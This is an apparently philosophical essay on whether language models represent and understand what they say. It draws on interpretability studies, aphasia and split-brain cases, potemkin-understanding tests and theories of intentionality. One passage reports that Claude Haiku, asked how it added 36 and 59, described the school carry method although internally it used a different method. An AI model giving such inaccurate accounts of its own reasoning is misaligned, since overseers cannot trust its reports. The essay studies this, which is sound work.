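Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal state causes it to write a particular later word and also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for that word. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model must already represent "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Weakening the features for the planned word made models that had succeeded do worse, and strengthening them helped models that had failed.

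Hanna and Ameisen find that the models also plan in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where "is 1" is hardly a stock phrase. They use this example to answer the objection that the model treats the familiar phrase "an accountant" as a single unit. The result for rhyming couplets was weaker. Steering the larger models toward a new rhyme often changed the last word, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original ones had. *What’s the plan?* (2026), which also compares several language models, reports planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku. Models from more than one company can therefore prepare for a later word, though small models seem to do so inconsistently.

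Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a group of internal states, the "J-space", that hold what Claude is ready to put into words. Anthropic says that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. This is close to what Evans required, because Claude can use the same state in many different thoughts about France. Claude also uses these states when it reasons silently. When the researchers prevented Claude from using them, it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions but still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts. A fluent new sentence is therefore poor evidence that a model used this kind of state to produce it.

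The experiments drew on a neuroscientific theory of how information becomes consciously accessible. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) addresses the further question in its title, which concerns step 5 rather than step 3.

### Understanding as grasping connections

Whether any of this amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding means "seeing connections", as Wittgenstein put it. Someone might memorise every departure in a railway timetable and still not realise that a late train from Leeds means missing the last one from York. A person who understands the timetable sees how its parts depend on one another and can work out what would happen if one of them changed.

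Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the many ways one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate feature does. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects concepts into facts. It learns some of these facts during training, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and updates others as it works, such as the state of the Othello board. It has principled understanding if it connects many facts through one rule, as the addition network learned to do.

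These tiers only partly match the four senses of understanding introduced at the beginning. Linguistic understanding requires concepts, and a stored fact is something like a belief, though a tier can be present in a system that has no intentions. Principled understanding is meant to cover explanatory understanding. None of the tiers requires conscious understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition network meets the main conditions philosophers place on explanatory understanding, because it relies on facts of geometry, brings thousands of sums under one principle and handles new cases correctly. But a pocket calculator also handles new sums by a compact general method, and few people would say that it grasps why the answers are right. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that engineers gave the calculator its method, whereas the network learned its own. That difference is real, but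 relying on it makes understanding depend on how a system acquired its method as well as on the connections the method contains.

They also accept that the network's understanding is "crystallized", because its method stays fixed once training ends. In 2025 they thought language models usually had trouble finding a new rule on the spot, as the ARC-AGI puzzles require. Newer models do much better on these puzzles, but researchers would have to trace the models' internal states to learn whether they do so by forming a rule like the addition network's.

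### Does a useful state represent anything?

A climate model simulates the movement of air, and a trained classifier could find jet streams in its numbers even if none of its variables represents a jet stream. Yet nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. A sceptic can argue that the Othello network doesn't understand its board either, since perhaps only the researchers' probes pick out the board.

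Beckmann and Queloz give three replies. First, simple linear probes can read the board, so extracting it doesn't require a clever classifier. Second, the patterns for neighbouring squares lie near one another, roughly reproducing the grid. Third, changing the pattern for a square changes the network's moves. The second reply is the weakest, because a fainter grid also appeared with an untrained network, and nobody has shown that the trained one uses the layout. The third is the strongest, but it doesn't fully distinguish the network from the climate model, whose simulated weather would also change accordingly if someone shifted the jet stream in its numbers.

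A state can cause something without being about it, as a tap's position changes the flow of water but isn't about water. Beckmann and Queloz therefore also require that the system exploit the state in a way that explains its success. The Othello network meets this condition, since it finds legal moves by using a state that matches the board. The network's training history also supports the claim that this state is about the board. Training kept the state because it improved the network's predictions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state can acquire a function this way.

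It is still hard to say exactly what the state represents. A program generated the 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, so there were no players and no discs. The state could represent a board, a position in an abstract game, or merely which names may come next in a list. The interventions make the last option less plausible, because altering one square changed several possible moves at once, as the rules of Othello require. But they can't distinguish a board from anything else with the same structure. Similarly, the addition network's states could represent hours on a 113-hour clock just as well as numbers.

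Haiku's Texas features have an advantage here because they respond to a word that people have long used for a particular place. If Haiku really takes words over from earlier speakers, the history of the word may settle what the features refer to. Swapping the features shows that they have the right role in Haiku's reasoning, but that alone can't show that they refer to Texas. Similarly, the matching thoughts of the two Leverriers didn't show that both had a planet to refer to.

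### Many mechanisms at once

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one route that estimates the total at about 92 and another that works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it gave a good explanation of a different method, the one taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 and carry the 1.

Beckmann and Queloz say that language models use a "motley mix" of mechanisms. The Othello network has a representation of the board, but it also has rules of thumb that apply only to particular squares, and other parts that track how far the game has gone. Near the end of a game, it seems to rely less on its representation of the board. In other models, researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but the model's responses to the subject matter can override it. Such a model is less likely to accept a valid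 argument whose conclusion is that some apples are institutions. Beckmann and Queloz infer that we can't tell from a model's success, even across a wide range of cases, whether it used a general principle or many shortcuts.

People use shortcuts too, and we don't conclude that they never understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle, which makes their understanding more trustworthy. There is also evidence that a model's general and specialised mechanisms are partly separable. When Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs, it became worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact. A shortcut behind one statement therefore isn't evidence against the representation behind another. Researchers have to examine statements one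 at a time, and their methods still fail on many of them.

### From representing to understanding

These experiments show that some networks handle new cases by using internal states that vary with the subject matter and can be wrong about it. They can't establish the claim in step 3 that supplying content requires representation. But they are a problem for anyone who is sure that machines represent nothing and concludes that whatever they say must have been in the input. The answers to the unseen sums and the legal moves on impossible boards weren't in the input. Searle's man in the room could do all the rotations without knowing that they concerned numbers, but on a theory like Millikan's his ignorance wouldn't matter.

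None of these experiments traced a conjecture like Leverrier's, either. Rules determined the legal moves and the sums, and the capital of Texas was already known. The poems were new but made no testable claims. To support step 3 for conjectures, researchers would have to find the state that represents a model's hypothesis, alter it, and see whether the model's predictions change to match.

Step 4 is the claim that whatever represents in this way understands. By Beckmann and Queloz's standard, the Othello network understands the state of the board. But it has no linguistic understanding, and it learned from random moves, so nothing in its training favoured winning. We would hesitate to say that a person understood Othello if they could follow every disc on the board but had no idea that the players were trying to win.

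## Can producing a statement and understanding it come apart?

The German physician Carl Wernicke had a patient who talked freely but couldn't understand other people or find the right words. After her death he found damage in the upper part of her left temporal lobe, as *Intracranial recording in patients with aphasia using nanomaterial-based flexible electronics* recounts. Doctors named this fluent kind of aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, after Wernicke, who first described it in 1874.

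Such patients are a good test of step 4, the claim that anything that represents what its statement is about also understands the statement. Nobody doubts that people represent things, so if a person can produce a new and meaningful statement without understanding it, representing what a statement is about isn't enough for understanding it.

### Fluent aphasia

*Speech and Language Therapists' Views and Experiences* reports that Wernicke's aphasia accounts for 15% of aphasia cases just after a stroke and 5% a year later. *Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* describes MK, a Danish patient who could say "Actually I feel very good" and, when describing a picture, "There is a tree. There is also a flagpole." He scored 48 out of 60 on a test of spoken comprehension, but he failed questions such as "Is a dog larger than a horse?" and couldn't say whether July comes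 before May. He could follow an instruction to point with the pen to the book, but he got "Point to the book with the pen" wrong because he always used the objects in the order he heard them.

We might doubt, by Evans's standard, that MK was thinking about dogs and horses at all. But he may have known which animal is larger and failed to understand the question. Showing him photographs of the two animals would help to settle this. *From thought to language* favours the second explanation, since it describes Wernicke's aphasia as a failure to link words to concepts rather than a disorder of thought.

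MK's sentences are weak examples of speech without understanding. He could see the flagpole, so he presumably knew what he was saying about it. Other patients are much harder to follow. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* reports on eight people whose phrases averaged more than six words but who made errors such as "papple" for "apple". *Neologistic jargon aphasia and agraphia in primary progressive aphasia* describes jargon made of real words that don't suit the situation, or of invented words that don't sound like the right ones. Patients may keep talking without noticing that nobody can follow them. When speech is this incoherent, it may contain no statement for the patient to understand.

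A clear case would be a patient who says something coherent and informative but then can't understand the same sentence. A researcher could look for one by playing MK's sentences back to him among altered ones, such as "There is a flagpole in the tree". Even if he couldn't tell his own sentences from the altered ones, he might have understood his own while he was saying them.

### Invented reasons

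Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, each half receives input from only the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and usually only the left half can speak. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues used this separation to ask one half of the brain about something the other half had done.

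*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a well-known experiment in which researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. When he then picked matching cards, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. His speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow. Asked to explain his choices, he answered that the claw goes with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that he could have said "I don't know" but made up a plausible story from background knowledge. *A little history goes a long way* reports that another time, the experimenters showed the command "stand up" to the right hemisphere, and the patient stood and explained that he needed to stretch.

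People with undamaged brains do something similar. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps that participants said afterwards they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Detection rates did not depend on how alike the two faces were.

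Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of unswapped choices. Some people praised a feature found only on the face they had rejected, so it can't have been their reason for choosing. But others mentioned something about the face they had really chosen, and many explanations were too general to fit one face better than the other. So we can't tell from the experiment how often people invent their reasons. The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched jams and teas after shoppers had chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

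All these speakers understood their words. The patient knew what a shovel was and what people use it for, and he presumably believed his answer. But he didn't know why he had picked the shovel, so he lacked explanatory understanding even though his linguistic understanding was intact. Haiku also lacked explanatory understanding when it described its own addition as the method taught in school, but we can't assume that Haiku understood its words.

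### Writing better than choosing

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West and colleagues, proposed that language models produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write an answer, such as a summary of an article, and separately to pick the right answer from a list. They also asked questions about text the models had just written.

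On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse at picking the right one. GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when the wrong ones had subtle errors. People's accuracy stayed high. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, and then wrote that the story mentioned only one design.

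The comparison with humans is weak because the people who wrote the datasets' answers weren't the ones who took the multiple-choice tests. The study therefore didn't show that individual people choose at least as well as they write. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own text almost perfectly. Johansson's participants are a reason to test this, although they were wrong only about their own earlier choice and correctly described the photograph in front of them. Still, people answered questions about the models' text better than the models did.

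GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. West and colleagues' possible explanation is of more lasting interest. They suggest that training directly rewards a model for producing text like the text it has read, and rewards understanding only where it helps the model do that.

### What an exam can certify

We usually trust a person who can define a haiku to know what a haiku is. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask what justifies this trust, since a definition is only one of countless things a person could get right or wrong about haikus. They answer that people misunderstand in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

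They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that anyone whose interpretation is in *F*ₕ and who answers all of them correctly must have *f*\*. Suppose people only ever make two mistakes about haikus, and consider a machine that makes a third:

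| Syllables in each line | Correct answer | Person who expects 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three short lines | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| 5-8-5 | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| 3-3-3 | Not a haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku |

The second poem is a keystone, because only people who understand haikus get it right. The machine also gets it right, but gets the third wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress visitors. They conclude that a human exam is valid for language models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. But it would be enough for models to make only mistakes that people also make, even if they don't make all of them.

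The same reasoning limits what we can infer from failure. A person who can't count five mugs in a clear photograph probably can't count, but a machine may fail because of how it processes images.

### Definitions without examples

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to write an example, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models misjudged about 28% of the examples and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

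They also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate conversation, to say which it was. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in under 2%. So some of the failures come from using a concept inconsistently rather than from having a consistent but wrong idea of it.

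A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human baseline and that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also objects to the paper doubling its error rates. The paper doubles only the rate for judging examples, so that a score of 1 means guessing, and reports the result as 0.55. The post also halves the figures for writing and editing, which understates the models' errors on those tasks.

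The lack of a human baseline is a serious problem. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than measurements. Writing and editing also take skill as well as understanding. A critic may know exactly what a Shakespearean sonnet is and still write a bad one, so judging examples is the fairest of their tests. They also checked whether giving a single definition was too easy a test of understanding. When they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well, its performance on ten further examples improved only modestly.

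### The same gap in newer tests

A similar gap appears when models reason about what people think. If a shopper takes a sealed carton of milk to the till without knowing that the milk is sour, we expect them to pay for it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, used stories to test whether small open models could identify a character's state of mind and predict the character's behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B identified the state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Random guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model was making a systematic mistake.

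When the prompt included a reminder of the character's state of mind, the second figure rose to 63.2%. The model could often use the information but didn't do so without help. Worked examples raised the same figure to 66%, but they lowered the model's score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14%. For this model, naming a state of mind, predicting what follows from it and judging the result are evidently three separate abilities.

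Larger models from 2026 also sometimes fail to act on what they have worked out. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs sound problems with versions made impossible by changing one detail. On 14 of 30 flawed problems, Claude Sonnet 5 ran the check that exposes the flaw but still reached the wrong conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the problems it got wrong. In five of those, it then gave numbers for a situation that couldn't exist, such as a structure carrying a load that would already have made it collapse.

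### Right once and right every time

The best models of late 2026 rarely get simple questions wrong, but they don't always get the same one right twice. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 easy questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all, some with pictures. They ran each of the 544 six times on 18 models. Their strictest score is the chance that 16 answers, four for each version of a question, are all correct. If a model gets one of its six answers to a version wrong, only a third of the possible draws of four (5 of 15) are all correct, so that one mistake cuts the score for the question by two thirds.

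The last column below shows what the strict score would be if a model's errors fell at random, which is the single-try score multiplied by itself 16 times:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | If errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

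The real scores are much higher than those in the last column, so errors cluster on particular questions. But the errors mostly don't carry over to variants of those questions. When one of the twelve best models made a mistake in a set of four versions, it usually did so on only one version and got the other three right every time. A person who thinks that haikus go 5-8-5 would fail all four. So the models seem to have the relevant concept, but something about a particular wording or picture can stop them from applying it.

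Most of the errors are weak evidence of a gap in understanding. About 73% were failures to see what was in a picture, and someone who miscounts mugs still knows what a mug is. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle even though the question had changed a crucial detail. These errors are better evidence of a gap, because the model answered a new question as if it were an old one.

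### Do people and models fail in the same ways?

Kelly and colleagues also compared the accuracy of people and models on 19 kinds of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

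Some of this may come from how the researchers chose the questions, since they kept only those that at least one model had failed. If models are good at deduction, a deduction question has to be unusually tricky for one to fail it, and it will then probably be hard for people too. The correlation may therefore exaggerate the difference.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether an argument would change their minds. They agreed with people only slightly (0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but considerably more with one another. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) found that models are better at noticing when a story clashes with its setting, as when a diner gets chopsticks and then a pizza, than when someone in the story acts out of character. Human readers were equally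 sensitive to both.

By contrast, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and models share some of the mechanisms behind everyday reasoning. In one of its problems, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and the task is to say where Chicago is now. When people who had got such problems wrong saw them again later, they repeated their answers with moderate consistency, so the errors weren't just noise. People and models therefore have some failures in common, but not enough to certify a machine with a human exam alone.

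### Human understanding is patchy too

The forum post is right that people can memorise definitions they can't apply. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) describes the opposite case. A writer may notice and correct an edit that wrongly casts doubt on an observed result, without being able to explain why the result and its cause are separate matters. So being able to state a definition is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding, even in people.

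People aren't perfectly reliable either. On the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, even though the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of four people solved. They attributed all the remaining human errors to slips rather than faulty questions. Nobody asked people to get 16 versions right in a row, so we don't know how far their accuracy would drop on that test. If a person can miss an easy question and still understand it, a model's occasional miss doesn't prove that the model doesn't understand it.

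This reply works well against anyone who treats a single absurd mistake as decisive, but it doesn't show that models understand as people do. A tired person who miscounts can usually find the error by counting again, whereas some models fail the same version of a question on every try. A person who has just said that a structure would collapse is also unlikely to then calculate how it behaves afterwards, though researchers would have to test engineers under the same conditions to be sure.

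### Is step 4 false?

Step 4 is false if "understands" means explanatory understanding. The split-brain patient had thoughts about his choice of the shovel but was wrong about why he chose it. Step 4 is probably also false if "understands" means linguistic understanding. If MK could pick out the larger animal in photographs, he represented the fact that horses are larger than dogs, even though he couldn't understand a simple question about it.

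MK could follow many questions and commands, and the patient could have said a lot about shovels, so neither is an example of someone who represents things but understands nothing. A defender of step 4 can therefore make a weaker claim, that anything that represents a thing understands at least something about how that thing connects with others. None of the human cases refutes this.

The machine tests can't refute it either, because they record only answers. When GPT-4o defines ABAB and then writes lines that don't rhyme, it may have no internal representation of the rhyme scheme, in which case step 4 doesn't apply. Or it may have one and fail to use it when writing. The reminder that helped Llama suggests that Llama had a representation it wasn't using, but doesn't prove it.

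The tests count against treating understanding as all or nothing. Llama could say what a character believed but needed help to predict what the character would do. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* could solve nearly every kind of question but missed particular versions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial "functional understanding in bounded domains" but denies that they have experiential understanding. On that view, we should ask how many connections a system can make, how reliably it makes them, and how much help it needs.

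If understanding comes in degrees, a defender of step 5 has to specify what degree of it requires consciousness. It is hard to believe that a system must be conscious if it can define a rhyme scheme but not follow one. It is also hard to say which further success would mean that it must be.

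## Is consciousness needed to mean something new?

A defender of step 5 doesn't have to say what degree of understanding requires consciousness. They can argue instead, as some philosophers do, that without experience nothing can be about anything in its own right. If this is right, a system with no experience has no content of its own, so it can't understand a statement in any of the four senses. One of the four, conscious understanding, requires consciousness by definition, so the dispute is about the other three.

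### Searle's connection principle

In 1990, ten years after the Chinese room, Searle argued for what he called the connection principle, that any mental state that is about something must either be conscious or be the kind of state that could become conscious. Leverrier still believed in Vulcan while he slept, which fits the principle because he would have thought consciously about the planet if someone had woken him and asked.

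The argument relies on what Searle called aspectual shape, the way in which a thought presents its object. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, but someone can think of the planet as one without thinking of it as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives a simplified version of the argument:

1. Every state that is about something has an aspectual shape.
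2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
3. Therefore every state that is about something is conscious or is a disposition to have conscious states.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Searle thought that only experience could settle whether someone was thinking of the evening star or the morning star, and that no facts about neurons or behaviour could.

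The example of Vulcan seems to support his case. An astronomer in 1860 could have believed in a planet that disturbs Mercury while doubting that Lescarbault had seen one. Nothing in the sky matched either "the planet that disturbs Mercury" or "the planet Lescarbault saw", so the difference between the two thoughts must have come from the thinker. But it needn't have come from the thinker's experience. On a conceptual-role theory, it is enough that the first thought leads to calculations about Mercury's orbit and the second to questions about Lescarbault's telescope.

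Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle's notion of aspectual shape presupposes consciousness, and that the argument fails with a more neutral notion. *Consciousness and the first person* makes the related objection that Searle wrongly assumes subjectivity implies consciousness.

Searle meant his Connection Principle to conflict with cognitive science, but Fodor and Lepore argue in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that he never found a plausible version that does. On one version, every unconscious thought could itself have been conscious. Their counterexample is a word on the tip of the tongue. People who can't quite recall a word guess its first letter and number of syllables correctly more often than chance, which suggests that a representation of the word is already active. Once the word comes to mind, the representation has very different effects. If a mental state's effects partly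 determine what kind of state it is, the earlier state may be one that could never have been conscious.

A more modest version is that only something that is conscious at some time could have states that are about things. Fodor and Lepore find this plausible at first sight but harmless, because the unconscious thoughts that psychologists study belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. But it would rule out such states in a language model without experience, so the tip-of-the-tongue example doesn't help someone who wants to reject step 5.

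Their other complaint is more useful. As they read him, Searle argues only that he can't think of anything besides potential consciousness that could separate original intentionality from the imitation. They reply that he hasn't explained why the difference shouldn't be "relative humidity or time of day instead".

### What could experience add?

*Consciousness and Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2022) recounts that for decades philosophers widely assumed consciousness and intentionality were independent. The phenomenal intentionality theory rejects this assumption. It holds that some experiences are about things just by being the experiences they are, and that everything else that is about something gets its aboutness at least partly from them.

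Terry Horgan and John Tienson defended the first part of this in 2002. When you see a red pen on a table, you see the red as the colour of an object in a certain place, rather than feeling some redness and then working out what it belongs to. They think conscious thoughts have a distinctive feel too. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same in your head, but switching between the two readings seems to change the experience.

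Supporters also imagine a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that sends it the signals a normal brain would receive. It seems to believe that it is lying on a beach with a cold drink. If it does believe this, the belief has content that doesn't depend on the brain's surroundings. But this only suggests that experience can be enough for content. A system without experience might still get content in another way.

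Uriah Kriegel's argument for the theory starts from things that don't exist. He points out that these three claims can't all be true:

- We can represent things that don't exist.
- We can't stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist.
- Representing something involves standing in a relation to it.

Kriegel rejects the last claim. His example is Bigfoot, but the same applies to Vulcan. Leverrier was thinking in a certain way, which we might call thinking Vulcan-wise, and his thought did not connect him to a planet. Thinking Vulcan-wise sounds mysterious until it is explained, and Kriegel suggests that it is having a certain kind of experience.

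In *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, Bourget and Mendelovici compare this sort of view with two alternatives, on which a thought relates us either to ordinary things or to abstract ones. A thought about Vulcan can't relate us to an ordinary thing, because Vulcan doesn't exist, but it could relate us to an abstract one, and some supporters of phenomenal intentionality prefer this answer. Kriegel finds it counterintuitive, because someone who thinks about Bigfoot has a flesh-and-blood animal in mind.

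Kriegel gives a good reason to deny that thinking about Vulcan is a relation to Vulcan, but a weaker reason to appeal to experience, because a conceptual-role theory can also explain the thought without needing Vulcan to exist.

### Rabbits, plus and quus

According to the argument from determinacy, only experience can give our thoughts definite content. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke described an operation, "quus", that gives the same answers as "plus" for these numbers but gives 5 if either number is 57 or more. So 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50, but 60 plus 7 is 67 and 60 quus 7 is 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations. Testing larger numbers wouldn't show that the person means addition, because a brain can deal with only finitely many sums, and a similar operation could differ from addition only beyond that limit.

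Similarly, wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so it is hard to see how causes could make a thought be about one and not the other. Supporters of the argument say experience determines which one the thought is about, because thinking of a rabbit is a different experience from thinking of its undetached parts. Woodward thinks the problem is more general, and that causal relations alone can't make anything be about anything.

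The problem looks worse for a new thought about something absent. Rabbits at least cause thoughts about rabbits, but Vulcan does not exist, so contact with it could not have made Leverrier's thought a thought about a planet rather than about a collection of undetached planet parts.

Experience can settle the content of such thoughts only if thinking involves enough experience. Someone who pictures a figure with a thousand sides and then one with a million sides will picture something like a circle both times. Any difference in how the two thoughts feel must come from something other than the images, and many philosophers report that they can't find one. When Robert Wilson had the thought that George Bush was president, he noticed sights and sounds from a speech on CNN. After a short break, he had the same thought again without noticing anything like that. Those who think experience settles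 content can reply that different experiences may have the same content, but they still need to find something in Wilson's second experience that made it about Bush.

Some supporters accept that thinking involves little experience. Angela Mendelovici holds that all genuine intentionality is a matter of experience, but she thinks our thoughts contain too little of it to account for everything we take them to represent. She says they represent the rest only in a derived sense. If so, Leverrier's conscious thought of Vulcan may have included little more than some words and a faint image, and the details of the planet's mass and orbit would have been derived content. Experience would then explain much less about how a person can make a detailed conjecture.

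The argument also has a consequence that many philosophers won't accept. If our thoughts have definite content and the physical facts don't fix it, then something nonphysical does. These philosophers can say that some physical facts, perhaps facts about function, do fix content, or they can agree with Dennett that content is less definite than we suppose.

Even if the theory is true of people, it may not support step 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory covers all actual states that are about something, not all possible ones. Every human thought might get its content from experience even if something else could get content another way. To rule out machines that understand without being conscious, a defender of step 5 must show that content cannot arise any other way.

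### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

The idea that content requires experience has two standard counterexamples. Five minutes ago you believed that monkeys like bananas, though you probably weren't thinking about it. Psychologists also attribute content to states that nobody can bring to mind, such as those involved in working out the grammar of a sentence as we hear it.

Galen Strawson answers that a belief you aren't thinking about has no content. On his view, having the belief is just being disposed to have the conscious thought. Searle says that the belief does have content, which it gets from the conscious thoughts it could produce. Christopher Peacocke raised a difficulty for this answer. Suppose a man says he isn't sexist, and his conscious thoughts on the subject aren't sexist, but he plainly behaves in sexist ways. We would naturally say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs,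 even though the conscious thoughts he is disposed to have are the opposite.

Kriegel instead holds that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would attribute that content to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts except those about derived content, which the interpretation is meant to settle. The account resembles interpretationism, except that content ultimately comes from the interpreter's experience. This makes a large difference for machines, because the experience no longer has to belong to the system whose state has the content.

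Theories that explain content by role or function don't require experience. Some philosophers, including Dretske, instead explain experience in terms of content. They hold that an experience is a representation that meets certain further conditions. If they are right, content can't depend on experience.

Suppose Leverrier is asleep, and a language model with no experience has just written that a planet orbits inside Mercury's path. The views seem to have these consequences:

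| View | Does Leverrier's belief have content? | Does the model's internal state? |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | No, he is only ready to have a thought | No |
| Searle | Yes, from the conscious thought it could produce | No |
| Kriegel | Yes, if an ideal interpreter would attribute it | Perhaps, by the same test |
| Role and function theories | Yes, from its role or function | Yes, if it has the right role or function |

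Searle and Kriegel hold that even a sleeping person's beliefs have content only because of their connection to someone's experience. Anyone who treats a machine's content differently from those beliefs because it is derived therefore has to explain why it matters whose experience the content comes from.

David Bourget and David Pitt suggest that some apparently unconscious states may be experiences we aren't aware of having. This protects the theory from counterexamples. It also makes it harder to be sure that a language model has no experience, because if people can have experiences they can't report, a machine might too.

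### Ideas that arrive during a break

A belief about monkeys isn't new. Psychologists have studied whether people can form new ideas without consciously thinking them through by looking at problems that people solve after setting them aside.

By his own famous account, the mathematician Henri Poincaré had been working on what he called Fuchsian functions, but put mathematics out of his mind during a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus in Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He carried on with his conversation, feeling certain of the result, and checked it after he got home.

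Poincaré's story can't show what happened in his mind before he reached the bus. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* cites Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who read Poincaré critically and found no evidence of unconscious processing. He might have had brief conscious thoughts about the functions and forgotten them, or the break might have let him drop an approach that wasn't working.

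In experiments, some people work on a problem without stopping and others take a break, called an incubation period. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 195 results from 52 studies. On average, a break improved performance by 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a break did better than about 65% of those who didn't. That figure would be 50% if breaks made no difference.

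That is a moderate benefit, but measuring it doesn't show its cause. *Creativity* lists several explanations besides unconscious work. People may be rested, come across something that reminds them of the answer, or forget a bad idea that was in the way. They may also keep thinking about the problem now and then when they are supposed to be doing something else.

What people do during the break could help separate these explanations. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), an earlier review, found that demanding tasks during the break reduced the benefit. That would make sense if people were secretly working on the problem, because a demanding task leaves less time for it. But for word puzzles, an easy task helped more than rest, even though rest leaves the most time to think about the puzzle. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit did not vary with how demanding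 the task was.

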